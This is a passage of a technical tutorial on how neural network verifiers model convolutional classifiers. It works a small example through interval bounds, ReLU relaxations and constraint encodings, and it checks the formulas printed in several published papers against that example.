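# How neural network verifiers model convolutional networks: padding, pooling, flattening and fully connected layers

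## What a convolutional network computes and what a verifier has to prove

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a set of inputs and tries to prove that the network behaves in a stated way on every input in the set. The usual motive is to rule out adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but which the network misclassifies. Testing can find such images but cannot show that none exist, because even a small greyscale image has too many near neighbours to test them all.

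Convolutional neural networks are routinely used to classify images, but proving things about them is difficult. They combine several kinds of operation (convolution over a padded image, max-pooling, flattening and dense layers), and a verifier has to express all of them in one mathematical form that it can bound or solve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The network is supplied in ONNX, an open format that training tools use to export networks, and the property in a companion format, VNN-LIB. The verifier has to build its own model of the layers from these files.

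### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as an array with three axes: channel (such as the red, green and blue parts of a colour photograph), row and column. A convolutional or pooling layer outputs an array of the same kind, called a feature map. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) uses the term for a single channel, while *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on verifying networks with max-pooling, uses it for the whole three-dimensional array. The second usage is more convenient for verification because a layer's bounds have the same three axes.

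A convolutional layer has one or more kernels, which are small arrays of weights. The layer places a kernel over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products and a constant, called the bias, to get one entry of the output. It then moves the kernel to the next patch and repeats the calculation. If the input has several channels, the kernel has a slice for each and the sum runs over all of them, so each kernel produces one output channel. The operation is linear apart from the bias. According to Dumoulin and Visin, it differs from a general linear map in that each output depends on only a few inputs and every position reuses the same weights.

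Two settings fix the geometry. The stride is the number of pixels by which the kernel moves between outputs. Zero padding is a border of constant zeros around the feature map, and designers add it mainly because kernels otherwise eat the edges of the picture. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a 240×240 image that ten successive 5×5 convolutions reduce to 200×200, a loss of about 30% of the image. For an input of side $h$, a kernel of side $k$, padding $p$ on each side and stride $s$, the output has side

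$$\left\lfloor \frac{h+2p-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1 .$$

The formula counts the positions the kernel can take along each side. Padding makes the side $h+2p$, so the kernel can slide $h+2p-k$ steps before it reaches the far edge. A stride of $s$ keeps only every $s$-th step, and the extra 1 counts the starting position. The floor matters when the last stride would overshoot the edge. For example, an unpadded input of side 6, with a 3×3 kernel and stride 2, gives an output of side 2, and the kernel never covers the sixth row or column. Pixels there don't affect the output, and a verifier's model has to reproduce this.

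A convolution in the strict mathematical sense flips the kernel horizontally and vertically before sliding it over the input. Deep-learning software skips the flip and computes cross-correlation, which is how PyTorch's *Conv2d* documentation defines the layer. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* explains that this makes no difference to training, because a layer that did flip its kernel would learn a flipped kernel. But a verifier starts with trained weights, so if its importer flipped the kernel, it would prove properties of a different network.

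After the convolution, the network applies an activation function to each entry separately. In most of this literature, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The input to the activation function is called the neuron's pre-activation. Max-pooling then replaces each window of the feature map, often 2×2, with its largest value. It works channel by channel, and the size formula above also applies to it when there is no padding.

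Flattening lists the entries of the last feature map as one vector, in a fixed order. The dense layers that follow, also called the fully connected head, each multiply their input by a weight matrix and add a bias, with a ReLU between consecutive layers. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues, 2022), which formalises networks inside a theorem prover, illustrates why flattening comes so late with a toy data set of 9×9 drawings of happy and sad faces. The arrangement of pixels around the mouth distinguishes a smile from a frown, and a list of 81 numbers no longer shows that arrangement. This matters for training, but for a verifier the only risk in flattening is getting the order of the numbers wrong, because their values do not change.

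Support for these operations was added to verifiers gradually. An early paper, *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018), defines a convolutional layer as three phases: weighted sum, ReLU and max-pooling. Its convolution has no padding and a stride of 1. Bai and colleagues include padding and stride explicitly in the verification problem.

### A network small enough to check by hand

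In this example, the input is a 4×4 image with one channel. Every row is 1, 1, 0, 0, so the left half is light and the right half is dark. The network has a single 3×3 kernel in which every row is 1, 0, −1, with padding 1, stride 1 and no bias. The output is also 4×4, by the size formula.

At each position the kernel adds up the three pixels in the column to the left and subtracts the three in the column to the right, which makes it a detector of vertical edges. At row 2, column 2, the left column sums to 3 and the right column to 0, so the pre-activation is 3. One row higher, the top row of the kernel lies on the padding and contributes nothing, and the result is 2. In column 1 the whole left side of the kernel lies on padding, so the kernel subtracts light pixels from zeros and gives −2 or −3. That negative response comes from the border alone; the picture has no edge there. On the right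 the picture is dark already, the zeros blend in, and the response is 0. The pre-activations are therefore

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 & 2 & 0\\ -3 & 3 & 3 & 0\\ -3 & 3 & 3 & 0\\ -2 & 2 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The ReLU turns the negative column into zeros. Max-pooling with a 2×2 window and stride 2 then keeps the largest number in each quadrant, which is 3 in all four. Flattening row by row gives the vector $v=(3,3,3,3)$, in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right.

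The dense head in this example computes two class scores, $v_1+v_2+2$ for class A and $v_3+v_4$ for class B. These come to 8 and 6, so the network predicts A.

Flipping the kernel in this example (rotating it by half a turn) negates it, so every pre-activation changes sign and the pooled vector becomes $(3,0,3,0)$.

### The robustness question

The property that most verification papers take as their standard is local robustness. Fix an image $x$ whose correct class is $c$, and a budget $\epsilon$. The input set contains every image $x'$ that differs from $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. The network is robust at $x$ if

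$$f_c(x') > f_j(x') \quad\text{for every such } x' \text{ and every class } j \neq c,$$

where $f_j$ is the score of class $j$. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a standard simplification: they append one more linear layer to the network that computes the differences $f_c - f_j$, so that the question becomes whether some outputs stay above a threshold. They set it at zero and let ties pass. Bai and colleagues ask for a strictly positive minimum. In both versions the verifier's job is to find, or at least to bound from below, the smallest margin over the whole input set. The competition files state the same thing from the other side. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a specification there describes a counterexample ("some other class wins"), and a verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

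This may not be the right property to verify. Kouvaros and Lomuscio compare two altered versions of one handwritten digit. One is brighter than the original, with a largest pixel difference of 17.16, and the other has random noise, with a largest difference of 16.02. The brighter digit should keep its class, but it is less clear that the noisy one should. An $\epsilon$-ball large enough to include a change of lighting therefore also includes images that no classifier should have to get right. Desmartin and colleagues likewise count the narrow scope of such $\epsilon$-balls among the main limits of robustness verification. As a remedy, Kouvaros and Lomuscio write brightness, contrast, shift and scale as extra layers in front of the network. The verifier still has to model the same convolutions and pooling behind those layers, so the plain pixel version is a reasonable test of how well it does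 so.

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses "complete" in this sense. Szász and colleagues define it more weakly, as recognising every true property as true. They point out that a search for adversarial examples that answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete under their definition, although it is not sound.

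The contest scoring suggests that the field values soundness more than completeness. Ladner and colleagues report 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for "unknown", and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer. Complete verifiers can be slow because the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means roughly that every known algorithm can need time exponential in the size of the network. Many verifiers are therefore sound but incomplete, and sometimes return "unknown".

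### Intervals, and what the padding does to them

The cheapest sound method is interval propagation. It gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value and pushes these pairs through the network, layer by layer. For a linear layer $y=Wv+b$ whose inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, Baader and colleagues give the output range as

$$W\,\frac{l+u}{2}+b \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2},$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The first part is the output at the middle of the input range. The second is the radius, and it uses absolute values because the worst case pushes each input in whichever direction does the most harm.

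If $\epsilon=0.1$ in the example and pixels may go slightly below 0 or above 1 rather than being clipped, every pixel has radius 0.1. The radius of a pre-activation is then 0.1 times the number of non-zero weights that lie on real pixels. Weights over the padding do not count because the padding is constant and an adversary cannot change it. Bai and colleagues accordingly add a constraint for each padded entry that fixes it at zero. Six weights count in the interior, which gives a radius of 0.6, while only two count in a corner, which gives 0.2.

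| Pre-activation | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −2 ± 0.2 | 2 ± 0.4 | 2 ± 0.4 | 0 ± 0.2 |
| Row 2 | −3 ± 0.3 | 3 ± 0.6 | 3 ± 0.6 | 0 ± 0.3 |
| Row 3 | −3 ± 0.3 | 3 ± 0.6 | 3 ± 0.6 | 0 ± 0.3 |
| Row 4 | −2 ± 0.2 | 2 ± 0.4 | 2 ± 0.4 | 0 ± 0.2 |

So two neurons with the same kernel can have intervals whose widths differ by a factor of three because of their positions alone. A verifier that mistakenly let the padding vary by $\epsilon$, like the image pixels, would compute a radius of 0.6 for every neuron. Its proofs would still be valid, because they would cover more inputs than necessary, but it would fail to prove some true properties. Padding with zeros is also a modelling choice. PyTorch offers other modes, including one that fills the border with copies of the nearest pixels. Those copies change with the image, so in this example the correct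 radius would be 0.6 everywhere.

Interval bounds are easy to compute for ReLU and max-pooling, because neither function's output can decrease when one of its inputs increases. For ReLU, the output bounds are the ReLU of the input's lower bound and the ReLU of its upper bound. A pooled value lies between the largest lower bound and the largest upper bound in its window. In the top left quadrant, the lower bounds after the ReLU are 0, 1.6, 0 and 2.4 and the upper bounds are 0, 2.4, 0 and 3.6, so the pooled value lies in [2.4, 3.6]. The other three quadrants give the same interval.

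The method fails at the head. Class A's score lies in [6.8, 9.2] and class B's in [4.8, 7.2], so the lower bound on A's margin over B is 6.8 − 7.2 = −0.4. Because this bound is negative, a verifier that relies on intervals has to return "unknown".

Yet the network is robust here. In each window the neuron nearest the centre of the image is never below 2.4 and its neighbours are never above 2.4, so the pooled value always equals that one neuron. The top left value $v_1$ is therefore a sum over pixels in rows 1 to 3, and the bottom left value $v_3$ is the same sum over rows 2 to 4. In the difference $v_1-v_3$ the two middle rows cancel, leaving four pixels from the outer rows. The same happens on the right. The margin is therefore 2 with eight pixel perturbations added or subtracted, each at most 0.1 in size, so its true minimum is 1.2. Interval propagation tracks only the range of each neuron,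 not how it depends on the pixels, so it combines the lowest $v_1$ with the highest $v_3$ and gets −0.4. Reaching both values together would require the pixels in rows 2 and 3 to increase and decrease at the same time.

### Relaxing the ReLU, and splitting it

To keep track of that dependence, a verifier can express neurons as linear functions of the input, or pass the whole network to a solver as a system of linear constraints. The ReLU is an obstacle because it is not linear, but this does not matter for the many neurons that keep the same sign over the entire input set. In the table above, the four neurons in column 1 are always negative, so the verifier can replace their ReLUs with the constant 0. The eight neurons in the middle columns are always positive, so their ReLUs are the identity. Only the four neurons in column 4 can have either sign, and their ReLUs are called unstable.

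For an unstable ReLU the verifier uses a relaxation: a set of linear constraints that contains every input-output pair of the operation, and usually some impossible pairs as well. Let the pre-activation $z$ lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, and let $y$ be the output. The triangle relaxation is

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The first two constraints come from the two linear pieces of the ReLU, and the third comes from the straight line joining its endpoints $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$. Together they enclose a triangle, which is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph and so, as Baader and colleagues note, the most precise convex relaxation that treats one neuron at a time. For the unstable neuron in row 2, where $l=-0.3$ and $u=0.3$, the upper line is $y \le 0.5\,(z+0.3)$. At $z=0$ the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.15. In row 1, where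 the padding narrows the interval, the excess is at most 0.1. Some popular methods (DeepPoly and CROWN, which are mathematically the same) keep the upper line but only one of the two lower ones, which makes them faster but somewhat less precise.

Minimising the margin over a relaxed network gives a number no higher than the true minimum. If it is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, it may come from a real adversarial example or from one of the impossible pairs that the relaxation allows, and the verifier cannot tell which from the number alone. Bai and colleagues say that their own method flags every image that an attack within the budget could flip, along with some that are safe. In the running example, the relaxation does not lower the minimum. The four unstable outputs never exceed 0.3, and every pooling window that contains one also contains a neuron that is at least 2.4.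 A linear solver given the largest neuron in each of those windows would therefore find the exact minimum of 1.2.

Larger networks can seldom be verified this easily, and complete verifiers then use branch and bound. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with $z\ge 0$ and one with $z\le 0$. In each case that ReLU is linear, and the bound may improve. The verifier drops a case once its bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. Four unstable ReLUs give at most 16 final cases, and each additional one can double that number, so the number of unstable neurons is a rough measure of how hard an instance is. Splitting alone may not be enough to prove the property. In the example, plain intervals would still return −0.4 in all 16 cases, because their bound is loose from discarding how the values depend on the pixels. A complete method also has to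 solve its final cases exactly.

Early complete verifiers passed the whole problem to general-purpose solvers and could handle only small networks. Branch and bound with linear bounds that take little compute can handle much larger ones, partly because, as Szász and colleagues point out, much or all of it can run on a graphics processor. The winner of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, uses this combination, and its developers list convolutional and pooling layers among those it supports.

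Verifiers differ in how they represent the convolution itself. Some rewrite each convolution as a large sparse matrix acting on the flattened image, then verify the result as an ordinary fully connected network. Others keep the kernels as they are and compute the bounds with convolutions. A third approach is to shrink the network first and verify the smaller one in a way that ensures the proof also holds for the original.

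## Notation for padding, pooling and flattening in one set of equations

All three approaches begin with an exact statement of what the network computes. An optimiser takes this statement as a list of variables, the equations and inequalities that connect them, and one quantity to minimise. So every number that arises between the pixels and the class scores becomes a variable, and every operation becomes a set of constraints. Bai and colleagues write out this list in the appendix to their CAPM paper, and the running example is small enough to fill in every line.

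### Pixels, layers and the marks on the symbols

The symbol $z_{l,c,m,n}$ is the entry in channel $c$, row $m$ and column $n$ of layer $l$'s feature map. Channels, rows and columns count from 0, and layers count from 1. Each layer's map has $c_l$ channels and is square, with side $N_l$. In the example, the input is $z_1$, with $c_1=1$ and $N_1=4$. Its entries are 1 in columns 0 and 1, and 0 in columns 2 and 3. The neuron earlier described as being at "row 2, column 2" is now at $(1,1)$.

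A new layer begins after each linear operation, meaning a convolution or a dense multiplication. Layer 1 of the example therefore contains only the convolution. Layer 2 applies the ReLU, max-pooling, flattening and the dense multiplication. Layer 3 holds the two class scores and performs no operation. In general, layers 1 to $k$ form the convolutional part, $t$ is the number of dense multiplications, and the last layer is $T=k+t$. The example has $k=2$, $t=1$ and $T=3$. The letter $k$ is easy to misread because the paper's text refers to $k$ convolution layers, while its equations contain $k-1$ convolutions.

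Separating a convolution from its ReLU suits the order in which the verifier works, although most diagrams keep the two together. The verifier cannot relax a ReLU until it has bounds on the ReLU's input. Bai and colleagues get those bounds by solving a smaller verification problem on the part of the network that ends at that input. Because each layer starts with pre-activations, each smaller problem ends at a layer boundary.

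Every stage has its own symbol:

| Symbol | Contents | Size in the example | Values at the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | input image with its border | 6×6 | 1s and 0s |
| $\hat z_2$ | convolution output, before the ReLU | 4×4 | −3 to 3 |
| $z_2^R$ | after the ReLU | 4×4 | 0 to 3 |
| $z_2$ | after max-pooling | 2×2 | all 3 |
| $\tilde z_2$ | flattened vector | 4 | (3, 3, 3, 3) |
| $\hat z'_3$ | output of the dense layer | 2 | (8, 6) |

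A hat marks a value that has just come out of a linear operation, and a prime marks a vector in the dense part. The ReLU needs separate symbols for its input and output. Code can overwrite a variable with `z = max(0, z)`, but in an optimisation problem $z=\max(0,z)$ is a constraint that only forbids negative values of $z$. In the example, the first column of pre-activations is negative for every image in the input set, so this constraint would exclude them all. With no images left, the verifier would find no counterexample and would report the property as proved.

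### Padding as a list of equations

The padded feature map has three regions. If $p$ is the padding on each side, the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$ of any channel belongs to

$$\begin{aligned}
S_l^{IN} &\text{ if } 0\le m<N_l \text{ and } 0\le n<N_l,\\
S_l^{UD} &\text{ if } -p\le m<0 \text{ or } N_l\le m<N_l+p, \text{ for any column } n,\\
S_l^{LR} &\text{ if } 0\le m<N_l, \text{ and either } -p\le n<0 \text{ or } N_l\le n<N_l+p.
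\end{aligned}$$

$S^{IN}$ is the feature map itself, $S^{UD}$ contains the strips above and below it, and $S^{LR}$ contains the strips to its left and right. The upper and lower strips run the full width of the padded map and so include the corners. The side strips do not include them, so no pixel belongs to two regions. The union of all three regions is $S_l$.

In the example $S_1^{IN}$ has 16 pixels. The upper strip is row −1 and the lower strip is row 4, with six pixels each, and the side strips are columns −1 and 4, with four pixels each. Together these make 36 pixels, or a 6×6 map, of which 20 are border. The padding constraint is then just

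$$z_{l,c,m,n}=0 \quad\text{for } (c,m,n)\in S_l^{UD}\cup S_l^{LR}.$$

Padding adds $4p(N_l+p)$ border pixels to each channel. In this small example, there are more border pixels than image pixels, but on a 32×32 map with padding 1, the border adds only 132 variables to the original 1,024.

### The convolution sum and its shifted index

The kernel that produces output channel $c$ is $h_{l-1,c}$, and $h_{l-1,c}(\hat c,M,N)$ is its weight for input channel $\hat c$ at kernel row $M$ and column $N$. With stride $s$ and bias $b$, the convolution is

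$$\hat z_{l,c,m',n'} = \sum_{(\hat c,m,n)\in S_{l-1}} z_{l-1,\hat c,m,n}\,h_{l-1,c}(\hat c,M,N)\;+\;b_{l-1,c},\qquad M=m+p-sm',\quad N=n+p-sn'.$$

Here $(m',n')$ is a position in the output and $(m,n)$ is a position in the input. For output row $m'$, the top of the kernel is at input row $sm'-p$, because the kernel starts $p$ rows above the image and moves down $s$ rows at a time. Input row $m$ therefore lies under kernel row $m-(sm'-p) = m+p-sm'$.

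The sum runs over the entire padded map, not just the patch under the kernel. The extra terms don't change the result because Bai and colleagues define the kernel as zero wherever its index falls outside the array. In the example, the sum for each output has 36 terms, of which at most nine are non-zero.

For the corner output $m'=n'=0$, the kernel index is $(m+1,n+1)$, which is valid only when $m$ and $n$ are each −1, 0 or 1. The kernel's left column, with weights of 1, covers three border pixels and contributes 0. The middle column also contributes 0 because its weights are 0. The right column, with weights of −1, covers one border pixel and two light pixels. The total is −2, as in the earlier matrix.

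### ReLU, pooling, flattening and the head

The ReLU keeps the shape of the map. Its constraint is $z^R_{l,c,m,n}=\max(\hat z_{l,c,m,n},0)$ for every position in $Q_l^{IN}$, the index region of a map before pooling. This region has its own symbol because pooling changes the map's side length from $q_l$ to $N_l$. In the example, $q_2=4$ and $N_2=2$.

Max-pooling with a window of side $k^M$ and stride $s^M$ is

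$$z_{l,c,m,n}=\max_{0\le i,j<k^M} z^R_{l,c,\;s^Mm+i,\;s^Mn+j}.$$

With a 2×2 window and stride 2, the top right output $z_{2,0,0,1}$ is the largest of the four inputs in rows 0 and 1 and columns 2 and 3. Their values are 2, 0, 3 and 0, so the output is 3. CAPM replaces this one constraint with a chain of ReLUs, which computes the same function but changes how tight the bounds are.

Flattening needs no arithmetic, but the optimiser still has to know which pixel goes where. The paper expresses it as a linear operation with an array of zeros and ones, called the flat kernel:

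$$\tilde z_{k,a}=\sum_{c,m,n} z_{k,c,m,n}\,(\hat W_{c,m,n})_a,\qquad
(\hat W_{c,m,n})_a=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=cN_k^2+mN_k+n,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each pixel goes to exactly one position $a$. A full channel takes up $N_k^2$ positions and a full row takes up $N_k$, so the formula lists the first channel row by row, then the second, and so on. For the example, it reduces to $a=2m+n$, which sends the four pooled values to positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a second channel, the pixel $(1,0,1)$ would go to position $4+0+1=5$. Some exported network files use a different order.

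The dense part alternates between two lines:

$$\hat z'_{l+1}=W_l\tilde z_l+b_l,\qquad \tilde z_l=\max(\hat z'_l,0).$$

The second applies only between dense layers. The example has a single dense layer, so only the first is needed:

$$\hat z'_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\\3\\3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8\\6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The quantity to minimise is $d^{\top}\hat z'_3$, where $d=(1,-1)$ has 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other class. This quantity equals 2 at the original image.

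### The list that the optimiser receives

The whole verification problem for $\epsilon=0.1$ now fits in a small table.

| Operation | Constraint in the example | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Input set | $x_{0,m,n}-0.1\le z_{1,0,m,n}\le x_{0,m,n}+0.1$ | 32 inequalities |
| Padding | $z_{1,0,m,n}=0$ on the border | 20 equations |
| Convolution | $\hat z_{2,0,m',n'}=\sum_{m=m'-1}^{m'+1}(z_{1,0,m,n'-1}-z_{1,0,m,n'+1})$ | 16 equations |
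| ReLU | $z^R_{2,0,m,n}=\max(\hat z_{2,0,m,n},0)$ | 16 equations |
| Max-pooling | $z_{2,0,m,n}=\max$ of four values of $z_2^R$ | 4 equations |
| Flattening | $\tilde z_{2,2m+n}=z_{2,0,m,n}$ | 4 equations |
| Dense layer | $\hat z'_3=W_2\tilde z_2+b_2$ | 2 equations |

There are 78 variables and 62 equations. The difference is 16, the number of pixels that an adversary can change, and those pixels determine all the other variables. Comparing the two counts is a quick test of an encoding, because forgetting to constrain the border or leaving out a pooling constraint leaves too many variables free.

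Only the ReLU and pooling lines are non-linear. Bai and colleagues use the triangle relaxation for unstable ReLUs, of which the example has four.

A verifier can instead keep the unstable ReLUs exact. Kouvaros and Lomuscio do this with a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear problem in which some variables may take only whole values. For each ReLU they add a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

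$$z^R\ge 0,\qquad z^R\ge\hat z,\qquad z^R\le\hat z+M\delta,\qquad z^R\le M(1-\delta).$$

$M$ is a number large enough that the inequalities don't exclude any value the network can actually produce. If $\delta=0$, the second and third inequalities force $z^R=\hat z$. If $\delta=1$, the first and fourth force $z^R=0$.

For the unstable neuron in row 1 of the example, $\hat z$ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so $M=0.3$ is large enough. If the solver lets $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities combine into $z^R\le 0.5(\hat z+0.3)$, which is the upper edge of the triangle. A needlessly large $M=10$ gives $z^R\le 0.5(\hat z+10)$ instead, which at $\hat z=0$ allows an output of 5 where the triangle allows 0.15. The exact answer is the same for either $M$, but solvers usually begin by letting $\delta$ vary between 0 and 1, so a large $M$ gives them much looser bounds to start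 from.

### Why padding gets its own constraints

The 20 variables that are set to zero are included because CAPM solves the dual problem. The optimiser assigns a number, called a dual variable, to each constraint. It multiplies each constraint's violation by its dual variable, adds the products to the objective, and then minimises without the constraints. For an inequality, the dual variable must not be negative. At any point that satisfies all the constraints, the added terms are therefore zero or negative, so the new minimum cannot exceed the true one. This means every valid choice of dual variables gives a sound lower bound, and the verifier searches for a choice that gives a high one.

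Once the constraints are gone the variables can grow without limit, so the bound is finite only if the total coefficient of each variable is zero. For the pixels of the input map this requirement reads

$$\xi^+_{c,m,n}-\xi^-_{c,m,n}+\nu^P_{c,m,n}=\sum_{\hat c,m',n'}\nu_{2,\hat c,m',n'}\,h_{1,\hat c}\big(c,\;m+p-sm',\;n+p-sn'\big)$$

for every $(c,m,n)$ in $S_1$. Here $\xi^+$ and $\xi^-$ belong to the upper and lower limits on a pixel, $\nu^P$ to the padding constraint and $\nu_2$ to the convolution. Real pixels have no padding constraint, so $\nu^P=0$ there. Border pixels have no $\epsilon$ limits, so $\xi^+=\xi^-=0$ there. One equation thus covers all 36 positions. Its right-hand side is the convolution sum again, with the same kernel index but with the sum over outputs instead of inputs.

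For example, the verifier finds the lower bound of the corner neuron $\hat z_{2,0,0,0}$ by minimising that variable. Its coefficient in the objective is 1, so the dual variable of its convolution constraint must be −1 to cancel it, and the right-hand side above becomes $-h_{1,0}(0,m+1,n+1)$. That expression is −1 at the three border pixels in column −1. In column 1 it is +1 at one border pixel and two real pixels. The four border values go into $\nu^P$ and the two real-pixel values into $\xi^+$. Each real pixel contributes $-x-\epsilon=-1.1$, for a total of −2.2, which is the lower end of the −2 ± 0.2 that interval propagation gave.

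The border values drop out of the objective because it multiplies each $\nu^P$ by the constant on the right of its padding constraint, which is zero. Bai and colleagues can therefore delete $\nu^P$ from the final form of the problem and keep only the sums over $S^{IN}$. With these extra variables, the derivation doesn't need to distinguish real pixels from padding.

Other kinds of padding require changing one line. If the border held ones instead of zeros, the four dual variables would contribute $3-1=2$ and the bound would be −0.2. If the border copied the nearest pixel, the constraint would set the border pixel minus the nearest pixel to zero, and its dual variable would also enter that pixel's equation. The corner neuron would then depend on four real pixels with weights 2, 1, −2 and −1, which gives the radius of 0.6 found earlier for this type of padding.

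### The same network in other notations

Zhang and Xu (2025) divide the network differently in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, which computes a set containing every output the network can produce. They handle padding inside the convolution sum, where a term uses the pixel if its position lies inside the image and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over kernel entries, and the input row for each entry is $j=i_W+(i_y-1)s-p$, where $i_W$ is the kernel row and $i_y$ the output row. Subtracting 1 from every position and solving for the kernel row gives $m+p-sm'$ again. Because this version creates no border variables, it suits a program that evaluates the network or builds a matrix from it. CAPM's version makes the dual easier to derive.

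*DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) presents a tool for debugging verifiers. The tool takes a network on which a verifier gives a wrong answer and shrinks it while the error persists. Elsaleh and Katz describe every layer by a matrix $W^i$ and a bias vector $B^i$. A convolution is a layer whose $W^i$ is sparse and has a special structure.

| | Bai and colleagues | Zhang and Xu | Kouvaros and Lomuscio | Elsaleh and Katz |
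|---|---|---|---|---|
| First index | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Padding | border variables equal to zero | case distinction inside the sum | none, so maps shrink | inside the formula for the matrix entries |
| Convolution | sum over input pixels | sum over kernel entries, then a matrix | kernel times a patch | sparse matrix |
| ReLU after a convolution | opens the next layer | part of the convolutional layer | second phase of the convolutional layer | part of the layer |
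| Max-pooling | same layer as the ReLU before it | a layer of its own | third phase of the convolutional layer | no definition |
| Flattening | flat kernel of zeros and ones | row-by-row listing | array doubles as a vector | implicit in the matrix |
| Layers in the example | convolution; ReLU to dense; scores | convolution with ReLU; pooling; dense | input; convolution to pooling; dense | input; convolution with ReLU; dense (pooling left out) |

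The example has three layers under all four conventions, but they are a different three under each. Readers therefore learn little about a network's size from a statement such as "we verified a network with three layers" unless they know the convention.

The example does not quite fit the definition by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, which has no padding. A 3×3 kernel then turns the 4×4 image into a 2×2 map, here with all four entries equal to 3. Pooling reduces this map to a single number, but the head takes four inputs. A user could supply a 6×6 image with its border fixed at zero, but this works only for the first convolution, because for later ones the border has to be added inside the network.

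### Printed formulas against the running example

A reader who turns these papers into code should run the formulas on a small network first, because several contain slips. Some of these would stop a program at once. Zhang and Xu give the height of a convolution's output as

$$\left\lfloor\frac{h_x-h_W+p_h+s_h}{s_h}\right\rfloor,$$

where $h_x$ is the input height and $h_W$ the kernel height. For the example this is $4-3+1+1=3$, but the true height is 4. The expression would be correct if $p_h$ meant the top and bottom padding together. However, their matrix construction uses $h_x+2p_h$ for the padded height, so $p_h$ is the padding on one side and the formula counts it once instead of twice. The same expression appears in their definitions of average pooling and max-pooling, though it does no harm there when the pooling has no padding. A program with this error would produce a 3×3 map, pool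 it to one number and fail at the head.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio make a similar slip in their definition of pooling, which uses the kernel's side length instead of the pooling window's. With a 3×3 kernel, the first pooled value would come from rows 1 to 3 of a map that has only two rows. Their later constraints use the pool size and are consistent.

A swapped index is harder to notice. To fill the matrix entry in row $i$ and column $j$, Elsaleh and Katz need the kernel position at which input pixel $j$ affects output $i$. Their printed formula exchanges $i$ and $j$. In the example, it gives kernel row $m'-m+1$ instead of $m-m'+1$ and reverses the column in the same way, which rotates the kernel by 180 degrees. The pooled vector becomes (3, 0, 3, 0), as in the earlier example of a flipped kernel, and the scores become 5 and 3. Class A still wins by 2, so a test that compared only the predicted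 class or the margin would miss the error. The error would do limited damage to their tool in any case, because the tool keeps a smaller network only if the faulty verifier still fails on it.

The slips in CAPM's appendix would matter more to someone who followed the equations literally. In text versions of the paper, the first term of the flattening index is $c_kN_k^2$ instead of $cN_k^2$. The subscript may have been introduced during conversion from the PDF. Since $c_k$ is the number of channels, the example's pixels would go to positions 4 to 7 of a vector whose positions run from 0 to 3. The flattened vector would then be all zeros, the scores would be (2, 0) for every image, and the verifier would "prove" class A at any $\epsilon$.

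The dual problem also appears to have a sign error. Bai and colleagues set the dual variable of the class scores to $d$, but the coefficients cancel only if it is $-d$, just as the corner neuron needed −1. In the example, $-d$ gives the correct minimum margin of 1.2, while $d$ gives −2.8, which is a bound on the negated margin. The negated margin is negative at every correctly classified image, so a verifier with this error could never prove such an image robust. In the paper's experiments, the verifier proves many images robust, and fewer as $\epsilon$ grows, so the code evidently contains neither error.

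The running example is too simple to reveal every problem in these definitions. Zhang and Xu print the convolution's bias inside the sum over kernel entries, which would add it nine times for a 3×3 kernel, but the example's convolution has no bias. Their definition of a convolutional network also applies the activation to the final layer. The example's scores of 8 and 6 pass through a ReLU unchanged, but scores of −1 and −3 would both become 0 and tie. Elsaleh and Katz declare the kernel with the output channel first but index it with the input channel first, which makes no difference when there is one of each. A better test would use a network with two input channels, three output channels and a different non-zero bias for each kernel, and an image on which every class score is negative.

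## Rewriting the network as one large fully connected network

Apart from its bias, a convolution is a linear map, so a verifier can write each feature map as a vector and each convolution as a weight matrix, then treat the classifier as an ordinary fully connected network. The rewritten network computes the same function as the original, so in exact arithmetic a proof about either network holds for both. When Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2019) introduced *CNN-Cert*, a verifier that keeps the convolutions, they noted that existing methods often converted convolutional layers to fully connected ones.

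### One matrix for the border and one for the kernel

Zhang and Xu build the weight matrix as a product of two simpler ones. If $\tilde x$ is the flattened input of a convolutional layer and $\tilde y$ its flattened output, then

$$\tilde y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{conv}\,W_{pad}\,\tilde x+\tilde b\big).$$

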